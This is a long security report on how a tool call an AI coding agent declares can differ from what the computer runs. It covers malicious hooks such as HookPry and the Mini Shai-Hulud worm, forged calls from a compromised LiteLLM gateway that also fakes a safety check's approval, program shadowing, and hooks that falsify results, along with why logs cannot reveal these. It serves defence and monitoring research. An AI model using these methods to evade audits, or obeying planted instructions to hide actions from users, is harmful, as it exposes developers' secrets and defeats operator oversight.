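# Detecting hijacked tool execution in AI agents: why the logged call can look clean, and what runtime monitoring adds

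## How a declared tool call becomes an action on a computer

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Logs of agent activity consist largely of these requests and results. They are a reliable record of what happened only if the software carries out each request as written. If somebody tampers with that software, the computer can do something else, or something more, while the logged request stays harmless. Detecting this requires a second record, made outside the agent, of what the computer did.

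The *declared call* is the tool name and arguments that the model produces and the log records. The *executed action* is what the computer does in response: the programs it starts, the files it accesses and the hosts (other machines on a network) it contacts.

The model and the software that executes its tool calls are separate by design. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement as a five-step loop. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a call, the application executes code with the call's arguments, and the application sends the output back with the call's identifier. The model then replies to the user or makes another call. The only information the model receives about a tool is its description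 and the results it returns. The model could request the tool's code with another call, but the answer would come through the same software.

That software is the *harness*. Examples include Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the runtime layer that translates a model's output into operations on the host system. The harness typically runs with the privileges of the person who started it, so a program it launches can usually read whatever that person can read.

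### One command, two runs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to test a Python project. The model declares a single shell command, `pytest`, a common program that finds and runs a project's tests. Only the tests run in the clean run. In the hijacked run, someone has tampered with the software between the call and the computer, so a second command also runs, though the agent still gets an ordinary test report. The second command contacts an outside host and reads the developer's private key, a secret file that can let anyone who has it log in to other machines as the developer.

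| | Clean run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Declared call | `pytest` | `pytest` |
| Programs started | A shell, Python running `pytest`, anything the tests launch | The same, plus a second command |
| Files read | The project and its libraries | The same, plus a private key |
| Hosts contacted | None, if the tests need no network | One outside host |
| Result the model receives | A normal test report | The same report |

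### From the model's output to the start of the tool

Claude Code is a convenient example because Anthropic documents each stage. Li and colleagues note that other harnesses differ from it in their event names, configuration formats and ways of running commands.

The call begins as a block of structured text in the model's response. In the example, the block holds the tool name `Bash`, the command `pytest`, perhaps a short description, and an identifier that links the result to the call. The harness records the declared call in a transcript of the session, which it keeps in a file on disk. Researchers call such a record a *trajectory*. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence of triples of a reasoning step, an action such as a shell command, and whatever the environment returned. The paper adds that some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted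 form, so the log shows the actions without the reasoning behind them.

The harness next parses the call and checks that the tool exists and the arguments fit it. If either check fails, the harness returns an error to the model. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, this happens before any hooks run. A *hook* is a command or function that the harness runs automatically at a set event. Just before a tool call, Claude Code fires the `PreToolUse` event and gives each matching hook the tool name, the arguments and the identifier. The hook can let the call continue, block it or ask the user to decide. It can also return new arguments, which replace the old ones entirely. So the command that runs may differ from the one the model wrote, even if nobody has attacked the harness. When a hook approves a call, the reason it returns goes only to a debug log.

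Permission rules come after the hooks. Anthropic gives the full order: hooks, deny rules, rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback function in the surrounding application. A hook's approval does not override a deny rule. The rules also apply to the arguments as the hook left them, so if a hook rewrote `pytest` into a forbidden command, a deny rule would still block it. But the rules don't cover everything a permitted call goes on to do. In Anthropic's example, a rule against writing to a directory named `secrets` blocks the agent's file tools and shell commands that write there directly, but a script the agent runs can still write there by opening files itself.

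The harness can record the approval separately in its telemetry, a stream of usage events that it exports to a monitoring system. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists two relevant events. `tool_decision` records whether the approval was automatic or came from the user, and `tool_result` records the tool's name, whether it succeeded and how long it took. In Cowork, a sister product of Claude Code, Anthropic also records whether a configuration setting, a hook or the user made the decision.

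Operators should check the default settings before relying on any of this. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, operators must enable telemetry, and the logging of commands and tool arguments is a separate option that is off by default. An operator who enables only telemetry will see that a Bash call took place, but not that the command contained `pytest`. Cowork's events include the arguments but truncate any string longer than 512 characters and limit the total to roughly 4,000, so the end of a long command may be missing.

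### From the start of the tool to the result

For a shell command, the harness starts a shell on the developer's computer, and the shell starts `pytest`. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. When an agent calls one of these tools, the harness forwards the call and the server does the work. Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, including web search and one kind of code execution, on its own machines, so nothing on the developer's computer can record the executed action. The work is usually complete before the developer's application receives any trace of the call.

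To open a file or reach the network, a program has to make a request to the operating system, called a *system call*. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat2` opens a file and `connect` connects to a host. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on a tool that records system calls, gives the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug in a login module. That instruction can lead to a series of file reads, a compilation and a test run. The paper calls the gap between the instruction and the system calls a "semantic gap", and treats it as the main difficulty for any monitor, which has to establish whether the calls are a legitimate way to fulfil the instruction. The gap remains even when the log shows a command as specific as `pytest`, because the tests can launch other programs and open any number of files that the logged command does not list.

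The agent's *process tree* is its own process and every process it started, directly or through other processes. In the hijacked run, the second command is in this tree whether the shell, a test or the harness itself launched it.

By default, no part of the agent keeps a full record of activity at this level. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a helper script reads the folder that holds a user's login keys and uploads them. The transcript shows the command that ran the script, but not the files it read or the host it contacted. Claude Code can also record each shell command as a *span*, a timed entry in a trace, but according to Anthropic, the programs inside the command add entries only if they emit spans themselves. An attacker has no reason to write a program that does this, and Claude Code does not pass its telemetry settings on to those programs.

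Claude Code can also list the files that a shell command changed in a Git repository (a project folder under version control) and pass the list to hooks after the call. Anthropic describes the list as best effort and advises operators to use it to find what to review, "not to enforce a policy". The list would not help in the example, because reading a key changes no file and developers normally keep their keys outside the project.

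Recording the rest requires a *behavioural runtime monitor*, which records executed actions from outside the agent and checks them. Bühler and colleagues built one called AgentSpy, which runs the agent in an isolated environment and captures system calls and network traffic across the whole process tree.

When `pytest` finishes, its output returns to the harness. Claude Code then fires a second event, `PostToolUse`, and the hooks for that event receive the arguments, the result and usually the running time. A hook can replace the output before the model receives it. Anthropic warns that this changes only what the model sees, because any files written or network requests sent have already taken effect. Telemetry captures the original output, so it will differ from the replacement the model receives. The harness then sends the result to the model under the call's identifier. In both runs of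 the example, the model receives the same test report, so it has no reason to investigate.

### What counts as execution-layer hijacking

*Execution-layer hijacking* means replacing, altering or adding to the executed action after the model has declared the call, so that the declared call stays harmless. The hijacked `pytest` run is a case of adding. The change takes effect after the declaration, but the attacker may have set it up weeks earlier, for instance through an update to a plugin for the harness, the route Li and colleagues study. The term also implies that whoever made the change had no authority to make it. A company's own hook that rewrites commands works the same way as an attacker's, and a monitor that only compares calls with actions would find a mismatch in both.

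Prompt injection works at an earlier point. The attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, and the model acts on them. In the test project, a planted comment might lead the model to declare a command that sends the private key to an outside host. The computer then runs the command as declared, and the damaging command appears in the log.

A hijacked action can be hard to identify even when it is logged. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) considers agents on scientific computing clusters, where a poisoned job log might lead an agent to read files from another of its user's projects. The user's account permits every command, and a log of the agent's actions includes them all. The log does not show whether an action followed from the user's task or from the planted text, so a reviewer has to judge that from the recorded commands. In the hijacked `pytest`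 run, the log lacks the command the reviewer needs to see, because that command never went through the model.

Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions can help against prompt injection, but it cannot stop a command that the harness launches by itself. Li and colleagues make this point about hooks, whose commands the model neither selects nor interprets.

This report groups poisoned tool descriptions with prompt injection. The model reads a description of each tool's purpose, and an attacker who controls that description can hide instructions in it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, uses "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's metadata. It cites a test of seven prominent MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to MCP servers, in which most had no static validation against such instructions.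 The attack succeeds when the model makes a bad choice, such as picking the attacker's tool or handing over data that the task did not require, and that choice appears as a declared call.

An attacker can also use these methods one after the other. An injected instruction might lead a model to install a plugin that later hijacks its calls. The log would then show the installation but not what followed. Li and colleagues did not evaluate prompt injection, but they note that it could complement an attack through hooks.

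The phrase "execution-layer hijacking" has no established use in print, and related terms overlap in meaning. The closest match is *Tool-call hijack*, an entry in NHIMG's trade glossary, which defines the term as manipulation of the action after the model has apparently decided correctly. The entry distinguishes this from prompt injection and notes that definitions vary across vendors.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to agents, uses "tool hijacking" to mean replacing a tool with another of the same name. In one test, the swap happens after the model has selected the tool but before the call is sent, which closely fits the definition above. In another, the false tool is in place before the session begins. All three models in that experiment called the false tool every time and leaked data, but they completed only 17% of the tasks. That many failures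 would probably make a user suspicious. The attacker in the `pytest` example is more careful, letting the real tests run and leaving their report unchanged.

Other papers use these terms differently. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "execution layer" for tool calls, file operations and network communication, and "tool manipulation" for forcing an agent to invoke unintended tools or misuse legitimate ones. The "hijacked authorized agent" in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* is a victim of prompt injection. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* has a related category, time-of-check to time-of-use, for cases where something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. For example, a web page might change after an agent has planned its next step, and the agent may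 then carry out exactly the call it declared on a page that differs from the one it examined. A paper about hijacked agents may therefore have little bearing on the `pytest` case, and the quickest way to tell is to check whether its attack would leave a bad call in the log.

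## Where the substitution can happen

An attacker can interfere with a tool call at six points between the model's output and the returned result. The attacker can replace the requested action with a different one, add an action while letting the requested one run normally, as in the `pytest` example, or leave the action alone and falsify its result. Strictly, falsifying only the result falls outside the definition of execution-layer hijacking, because the executed action does not change. This section includes it because attackers can use the same hooks to do it, and because a false result can hide a replaced or added action.

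| Point | Call in the log | What runs | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between model and harness | The attacker's call | The attacker's call, as logged | The gateway |
| Hook before the call | `pytest` | A rewritten command, or `pytest` plus the hook's own work | A settings file, plugin or other source of hooks |
| Registered tool | The expected tool name | Another tool with that name | Something that can register tools, such as a script on a web page |
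| The tool's own code | The expected call | The tool's normal work, plus or minus whatever its author chose | The tool's developer or its distribution |
| Program found by name | `pytest` | Another program named `pytest`, or a changed script | A place where the shell looks for programs |
| Hook after the call | `pytest` | `pytest`, but the model receives a false report | The same sources as for a hook before the call |

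### A gateway between the model and the harness

Many companies send their agents' traffic to model providers through a *gateway*, also called a router or proxy, which offers several providers' models at one address. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual reasons, including managing keys, cutting costs and switching models when one fails.

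The gateway handles every prompt, response, tool call and tool result as readable text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the agent therefore cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute. If the gateway changes a tool call, a coding agent runs the changed version with the developer's authority.

Obsidian Security demonstrated this on Claude Code, using a compromised copy of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. According to the company's *Breaking LiteLLM*, the researchers started from prompt injection and asked whether an attacker could take over the response directly. They used a callback, an extension that LiteLLM runs on every request. Callbacks never appear in LiteLLM's administration pages, according to The Hacker News (2026). The callback replaced the model's response with a forged tool call and rewrote the context for a safety check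 so that the action appeared approved.

When the gateway is compromised, the harness has no other version of the response to record, so it logs the forged call as if the model had written it. The computer then executes the call as logged, so a monitor that only compares declared calls with executed actions would find no mismatch. At the other five points, the log holds a harmless call and the problem arises afterwards.

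A reviewer who finds the call may still misjudge its cause, because it looks as if the model misbehaved or followed a prompt injection. To show that the gateway was responsible, the reviewer would need the provider's record of the response to compare with the agent's log. Tool results also travel back to the model through the gateway, which could falsify them. The agent's log would then hold the true result rather than the one the model received.

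The attacker may be the gateway's operator or someone who has broken into it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in the wild that can manipulate tool calls or steal secrets. Obsidian's researchers demonstrated the second case, using a chain of flaws to turn an ordinary LiteLLM user into an administrator. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* documents attempts by outsiders to obtain the master key of LiteLLM gateways. Those attempts show that attackers want control of gateways, but not that anyone has used a stolen key to forge tool calls.

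### A hook before the call

Most major harnesses let a hook run before each tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which proposes using these hooks to enforce security policy, lists them in OpenClaw, Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI. In all five, the tool does not run until the hook returns its decision. Because the hook is part of the harness, a prompt injection that causes the model to request a bad call does not bypass it. An attacker who controls a hook gains the same position between the model's request and the tool's execution.

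A malicious hook can leave the call unchanged and add an action of its own, or it can change the call's arguments and so replace the action. What a hook can change depends on the product. Claude Code lets a hook rewrite a tool's input. GitHub's Copilot CLI has allowed this since April 2026, according to paolomainardi's (2026) bug report, *github copilot (v1.0.24) now support modifiedArgs*. Cursor applies a hook's changes to shell commands but not to file contents. In the forum thread *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a Cursor representative confirmed that the product writes the original text to disk, although the hook can still change the file's path.

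A reviewer would expect the transcript to show the model's version of the call, `pytest`. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that runs after the call receives the arguments sent to the tool, which should be the rewritten ones. Some harnesses may not keep both versions. Operators can test theirs by installing a harmless hook that rewrites a command, then checking which version each log contains.

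Claude Code has a partial safeguard in *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. If a hook changes a call after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, and returns no permission decision of its own, Claude Code can deny the call because the server has not reviewed the text that would run. If the model then repeats the changed call exactly, the server reviews it, and Claude Code discards any further changes from the hook. However, Anthropic largely exempts shell commands and file edits when the change comes from a command hook in a settings file or plugin. HookPry and the worm described below both use those sources, so this check would do little against a similar hook that rewrote commands.

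An attacker can put a hook in several places. Claude Code reads hooks from the user's own settings, from project settings that may arrive with a repository, and from an organisation's central settings. Plugins and *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task, can also contain hooks. Once the agent has used a skill, that skill's hooks stay active for the rest of the session. Hooks from all these sources are combined, so the user's existing hooks keep working when a new one is added.

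Most hooks start a program, which a monitor can see in the process tree, but some do not. A Claude Code plugin can register a JavaScript function that runs inside the harness's own process, and a hook can also be a web address to which the harness sends details of the call.

Harmless rewriting is also common. RTK, an open-source tool with about 48,000 stars on GitHub, uses pre-call hooks to rewrite agents' commands, and its users install it for that purpose. When the declared and executed commands differ, an investigator should therefore first ask which hook changed the command and who installed it.

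### HookPry: hooks that arrive with a plugin update

The largest experiment on malicious hooks used HookPry, an automated attack framework that Li and colleagues published in September 2026. Their attacker publishes a harmless plugin in a public marketplace, waits for people to install it, and later releases an update that adds or changes a hook. The attacker has no access to the victim's computer or repositories, injects no prompts and exploits no software bugs.

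In the Claude Code example, the update loaded three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval. The user had trusted the plugin once, and that trust extended to the new hooks. In one of the paper's case studies, a plugin offers security audits. When the model calls it, a hook collects passwords and keys from the environment variables, the settings that programs inherit when they start, and saves them to a temporary file. The plugin still returns a normal audit report.

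Li and colleagues wrote 40 attack cases covering ten objectives, such as stealing credentials, tampering with source code and using the victim's computing power. They ran every case on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five model backends, for a total of 1,000 runs. A run counted as a full success only if independent checks confirmed the intended effect on the system, not just that the hook fired or a process started. Of the 1,000 runs, 770 (77.0%) fully succeeded, 34 achieved part of the intended effect and 196 failed. No harness explicitly blocked a run.

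Success rates varied widely between harnesses, from 52.5% on Claude Code and 65.0% on Codex CLI to more than 90% on OpenCode, WorkBuddy and Hermes. They also varied by objective. Attacks that changed the harness's configuration to gain privileges succeeded 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.3% for attacks that tried to persist on the machine and 41.7% for those that needed a continuing remote connection. The paper attributes the two lower rates to network rules, filesystem rules and isolation. So ordinary restrictions can limit the damage from a hook even when it hasn't been recognised as malicious.

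Many of the attacks failed because the hook never started, not because a defence caught them in progress. The hooks fired in about 82% of runs, which implies that roughly 180 of the 230 runs without the full effect failed this way. However, the paper's figures are not fully consistent. For the cases that used the victim's computing power on Claude Code, it reports success in every run but also that only 87.5% of the steps in the attack mechanism started.

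The choice of model made little difference on some harnesses. On Codex CLI, the success rate was the same with every model tested, and on OpenClaw and Claude Code the standard deviation across models was at most 2.5 percentage points. The rate varied most on OpenHarness, from 62.5% with GitHub Copilot to 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. Li and colleagues explain that models use tools differently, which can determine whether the event that triggers the hook occurs. Once it does, the harness starts the hook's command without involving the model.

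In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tried to measure how much an attack's success depends on the model. They took 50 attacks from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, and built two versions of each for Claude Code. In one, a hook only gave the model the malicious description, and the model still had to call the harmful tool. In the other, the hook performed the harmful action directly. The direct hooks succeeded in 46 of 50 cases (92%), compared with 28 of 50 (56%) for the attacks that needed the model.

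The direction of the result makes sense, but the experiment probably overstates the effect of removing the model from the attack. The paper attributes the whole difference to that change, yet in 12 of the 22 failures among the model-dependent attacks, the hook never started, so the model had nothing to refuse. The model's behaviour could have caused at most ten failures, compared with four failures of any kind among the direct hooks. The 92% figure shouldn't be read as a general success rate for Claude Code, because it comes from a different set of attacks and a different model from the main experiment, in which Claude Code's rate was 52.5%.

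Li and colleagues also tested whether scanners could recognise the malicious plugins before anything ran. They used 40 malicious samples and 40 harmless ones with the same types of hook, and removed comments and names that would have given the answer away. The scanners were Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program; Semgrep, which searches code for patterns and was run with five generic rules; and HookPolicy, a set of eight rules the researchers wrote specifically for hooks.

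| Scanner | Malicious samples found, of 40 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 0 | 0% |
| Semgrep | 19 | 47.5% |
| HookPolicy | 20 | 50% |
| All three together | 21 | 52.5% |

All three scanners missed the same 19 samples, or 47.5% of the total. Running them together helped very little, because Semgrep and HookPolicy both caught the same 18 samples. None of the scanners flagged a harmless sample, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The 40 harmless samples were synthetic and simple, and with so few, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. The test did not include specialised commercial products or any tool that watches code as it runs.

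The 77% figure applies only after the victim has installed the plugin and received the malicious update. Li and colleagues did not measure how often either would happen with real users. They ran the attacks in temporary environments with synthetic files. These environments may lack the network rules and company policies that would stop some attacks in practice. The experiment does show that seven different harnesses would run a hook that arrived this way.

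Li and colleagues also considered a harness that does not let new hooks inherit a plugin's earlier approval. The attack's success rate would then fall to zero, because an unapproved hook never loads. They derived that figure from how the attack works and did not measure it in runs. They reported their findings to the vendors of all seven harnesses and had not received responses when they wrote the paper.

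### Hooks in real attacks

Criminals already use hooks to spread malware. In *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (July 2026), the security company Tenable describes a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud and a variant called Miasma, which spread through public package registries such as npm and PyPI. Tenable reports that the worm searches a developer's home directory for the settings of AI coding tools. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, it adds a hook that runs at the start of every session. The hook steals credentials and spreads the worm to every GitHub repository that the developer's access token can reach.

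The worm adds an action while leaving the developer's existing hooks working and the settings file valid. A session-start hook runs before the model has declared anything, so strictly it falls outside the definition of execution-layer hijacking. The effect for someone reading the log is much the same, though, because no declared call accounts for the theft. To record the hook, a monitor has to be running before the harness starts. The monitor's operator should also look closely at the hosts contacted, because the worm's control servers pose as `api.anthropic.com`, which Claude Code also contacts legitimately.

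Some coding tools, such as Cursor, read instructions for the model from text files. The worm adds an instruction to these files telling the model to run the worm's program without mentioning it to the user. This is prompt injection, so the resulting command appears in the log. Research papers sometimes use similar names for the two methods. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness hijacking" to mean steering an agent through files, skills and other material it reads, and looks for the resulting bad actions in the agent's trajectory.

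Tenable does not report how many developers had their settings changed. Researchers have also found flaws before any known attack. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 disclosure in which Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point Research showed that an attacker could use Claude Code's project files to run their own code and steal access tokens. That attack would start with the project itself, whereas Mini Shai-Hulud starts with a malicious package.

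### Replacing a registered tool

Harnesses and browsers keep a list of the tools available to an agent, and a declared call identifies a tool by name. If an attacker replaces the tool behind that name, the log still shows the expected name and arguments. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* tests this for tools on web pages. The attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component or a shared code library, and uses it to remove a legitimate tool and register a false one under the same name.

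The study varied when the replacement happened. It counted an attack as successful if the agent called the false tool and sent task data to the attacker.

| When the false tool replaced the real one | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Before the agent began its work | 100% |
| After the agent had listed the tools, before the model chose one | 0% |
| After the model had chosen, before the call went out | 0% |
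| After the first tool call | 0% |

The third row is the closest match to execution-layer hijacking, and the attack never succeeded there. The paper concludes that the replacement must happen before the tool's first use. This explains the last row, but not the two rows above it, where the replacement also came before the first use. The study's main experiment makes the result more puzzling, because the attack succeeded in 94% of runs when the false tool appeared during the task, on a preset trigger and before the first use of the real one.

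The zeros may have occurred because the test software kept the tool it found when it first made the list, so a later replacement never received the call. The paper does not check this. The tests also used a stand-in for WebMCP and ran the agents outside a real browser, and other software may look up the tool again just before each call. The zeros from this one test system therefore do not rule out the attack in general.

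The paper attributes the low task completion in its successful attacks to the design of its false tools. If a false tool returned valid results, the agent would probably continue as normal.

A tool's name in a log does not identify the tool's code. Claude Code gives its hooks both an MCP server's name and the source of the server's definition, such as a plugin or the user's own settings. Anthropic advises basing trust on the source.

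### The tool's own code

A tool can also be malicious from the start. The model picks a suitable tool and the harness calls it with the right arguments, but the tool's code does something different or extra. *MalTool* (2026) gives three conditions for such an attack: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and its code contains the harmful behaviour. The paper sorts that behaviour by whether it harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means leaking data, corrupting it or preventing people from using it.

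An attacker can make the substitution without tampering with the harness, either by developing the tool or by gaining control of it later and releasing a malicious version. The log accurately records the request to the tool, but not what the tool's code does. For example, if a mail tool sent each message as requested and also secretly sent a copy to an outsider, the log would look normal. A reviewer can compare the tool's description with its code before installation, unless the code runs on someone else's server. In that case, a monitor on the computer of the developer using the tool can't record the extra action either.

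### A program found by name

A shell command usually refers to programs by name. When the model declares `pytest`, the shell searches a list of directories in a fixed order and runs the first program it finds with that name. If an attacker has put another program called `pytest` in a directory that comes before the real one's, the attacker's program runs instead. Scripts have a similar problem, because anyone who can edit `build.sh` can change what a call to run it does.

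The false program may run instead of the real one, or run the real one and do something extra. In both cases the declared call is exactly what the model wrote, and the harness is unaltered. The attacker only needs to write to one of the directories, change their order or edit the script. A malicious package might do this during installation. A hook can have a similar effect, because Claude Code lets some hooks set environment variables for all later shell commands in a session, and the list of directories is normally one of those variables. Investigators should therefore record the full path of the program that ran, and ideally a fingerprint of its contents.

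*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* describes a comparable attack on tools in web pages. In one test, the false tool is in place before the session begins, and the attack works because the page keeps whichever tool registered first. It succeeded in every run, both with the three current models and with two older ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better models are unlikely to help, because the model already gives the right name and other software decides which tool that name refers to. Finding a program on a computer has the same weakness, though the details differ.

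### A hook that rewrites the result

A hook that runs after the tool can change the output the model receives. In another case study by Li and colleagues, a user asks for a security check of source code. The checking tool finds a hardcoded password and a flaw that lets outsiders run code. A hook then replaces these findings with a report of no vulnerabilities, and the model tells the user that the code is safe.

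The tool ran as declared, so a recording of its system calls would look normal. The harm comes later, when the user or the model acts on the false report, for example by publishing the insecure code. In the log, that decision looks ordinary because it follows a clean result. Attacks of this kind succeeded in an average of 71.4% of HookPry runs across the harnesses, from 33.3% on Claude Code to 100% on OpenClaw.

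If a hook replaces a built-in tool's output with something that does not have the structure expected from that tool, Claude Code ignores the replacement and uses the original output. It does not check the structure of replacements for MCP tool output.

Hooks also alter results for good reasons. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection attacks, describes a defence that masks passwords and other secrets in tool output before the agent stores the output or passes it on. The log may then hold only the masked version, even though nobody has attacked the system. Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses keep the original output and record each change to it. In Claude Code, an operator who records tool output in telemetry can compare the original with what the model received.

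## Why an audit of the declared call cannot reveal the substitution

The log of the hijacked `pytest` run contains the same call and the same test report as the log of the clean run, so even a more careful reader or a better model could not tell the two runs apart from the log alone. This conclusion depends on four premises. Any of them can fail in practice, and the log may then contain some evidence of the hijack.

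### The argument

Let *L* be the log of a run, including the declared calls and the returned results. Let *A* be any audit that reads *L* and decides whether to flag the run. The auditor can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model. The premises are:

1. *A* reads only *L*.
2. The hijack does not affect the log's entry for the call, for example because the change comes after the harness has written it.
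3. The returned result looks the same as in a clean run, and so does everything the harness logs afterwards.
4. The attacker does not choose which runs to hijack by anything that appears in the log.

Under premises 2 to 4, *L* has the same probability distribution in clean and hijacked runs. Now write *f*(*l*) for the probability that *A* flags a particular log *l*. Recall is the share of hijacked runs that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flags. Summing over all possible logs:

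recall = Σ *f*(*l*) · P(*l* | hijacked)

false-alarm rate = Σ *f*(*l*) · P(*l* | clean)

The two probabilities of *l* are equal, so the sums are equal too. A better auditor would change *f*, but *f* appears in both sums, so they would stay equal. Any increase in the fraction of hijacks the audit catches therefore raises its false alarm rate by the same amount.

Suppose an agent makes the same call in 1,000 runs, and an attacker hijacks 20 of them. An audit that flags 5% of the logs should flag 1 hijacked run and 49 clean ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are hijacks, is 1 in 50, or 2%. That is also the share of hijacked runs among all 1,000, known as the base rate. Flagging more runs does not improve it:

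| Share of logs flagged | Hijacked runs flagged, of 20 | Clean runs flagged, of 980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| 50% | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 100% | 20 | 980 | 2% |

These are expected numbers, and a real audit could catch more or fewer hijacks. If each log independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, the audit would miss all 20 hijacks about 36% of the time. Picking 50 logs at random would work just as well.

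Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this without probabilities. An auditor checks a claim about an agent, such as "a person approves every external email", and can answer that the records support it, contradict it or leave it undecidable. Zhao calls the auditor's rule for choosing an answer sound if it never gives a wrong definite answer. If two possible histories leave the same records, and the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must answer "undecidable" in both. One such claim is that a `pytest` run contacted no outside host, which is true in the clean run and false in the hijacked one. The version with probabilities also covers audits that accept some errors.

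Signing the log does not reveal the substitution. A *hash chain*, in which each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, can expose later edits, but Zhao shows that it cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on aider, a coding harness, by adding a hash chain to aider's own log, then making aider leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs. In the `pytest` example, the attacker does not need to falsify the log, so a signature would certify an accurate record of the call.

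Dai and colleagues also asked two models whether the logs from this test were faithful accounts of the runs, and included honest logs for comparison:

| Log | Called unfaithful by Claude Sonnet 5 | Called unfaithful by DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| Model's reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Sentence invented | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The omissions are the closest parallel to execution-layer hijacking, because the reader would have to notice something that the log does not contain. Neither model could do so reliably. Claude flagged these logs only slightly more often than honest ones, and DeepSeek flagged them less often. The samples are too small to show that the rates are equal, but the results fit the argument. Claude did catch every invented sentence, all of which appeared in the log. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 logs with invented sentences, but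 it flagged honest logs just as often, so this does not show that it could tell them apart.

Adding more reviewers does not remove this limit. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of forensic work on agent logs, notes that a tool log can show which argument was submitted and what result was returned. If the log lacks the evidence for a finding, the finding remains unsupported even when several reviewers agree on it.

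### Where the premises fail

Premise 2 depends more on where the harness gets the text for its log than on when it writes the log. A harness could write its log after the tool has finished and still copy the call from the model's original message, so the log would show `pytest` even if a hook had rewritten the command. If the harness instead logs the arguments it sent to the tool, the rewritten command appears, and an auditor can judge it like any other. The premise also fails when a compromised gateway puts a forged call in the log.

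Premise 3 fails if the hijack leaves a trace. If the shell waits for the attacker's second command, the call takes longer, and the harness may record its running time. The second command might also create a file that the agent later lists, or cause an error in a later step. A trace is useful only if it is more common in hijacked runs than in clean ones. Suppose 5 of the 20 hijacked runs are unusually slow, along with 1% of the 980 clean runs, or about 10. If an audit flagged slow runs, about a third of those it flagged would be hijacked, compared with 2% of all runs, but it would still miss 15 of the 20 hijacks.

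An auditor's recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than the *total variation distance* between the distributions of logs from hijacked and normal runs, which is the largest difference in probability between the two for any set of logs. If only a tenth of hijacks leave any trace and the rest produce ordinary logs, the gap is at most 10 percentage points for any auditor. The attacker can shrink it further, for instance by running the extra command in the background or, as in one of HookPry's attacks, by rewriting the tool's output.

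An attacker who edits the log itself runs a greater risk of detection. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 logs. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% and 42%, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10% by majority vote. All of them did better than chance, presumably because some of the changed entries clashed with the rest of the log. Execution-layer hijacking avoids this risk because the attacker can leave the log alone.

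Premise 4 fails when the attacker hijacks only certain kinds of calls. Li and colleagues designed HookPry's malicious hooks to be able to do this, acting only under chosen conditions and behaving harmlessly otherwise. Suppose the 1,000 `pytest` runs are part of a set of 10,000 runs of all kinds, and the attacker hijacks only `pytest` runs. An audit that flags every `pytest` call now has a recall of 100% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, but its precision is still 2%. Knowing that the declared call is `pytest` raises the chance of a hijack from 0.2% to 2%. This helps an auditor decide where to look, but it does not show which of the 1,000 runs the attacker hijacked. The auditor also has to know or guess which calls the attacker targets.

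Premise 1 fails whenever the auditor looks beyond the log, for example at the installed plugins and their hooks. This can reveal a danger that is not recorded in the log. But as Zhao points out, a configuration shows only what an agent could do, so finding a malicious hook does not establish that it ran.

### Logging the call later, or asking the model

Logging the call after the last hook has run would catch rewritten arguments, since an auditor could compare the final command with the one the model wrote. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) goes further and proposes blocking a call whose arguments no longer match the approved ones.

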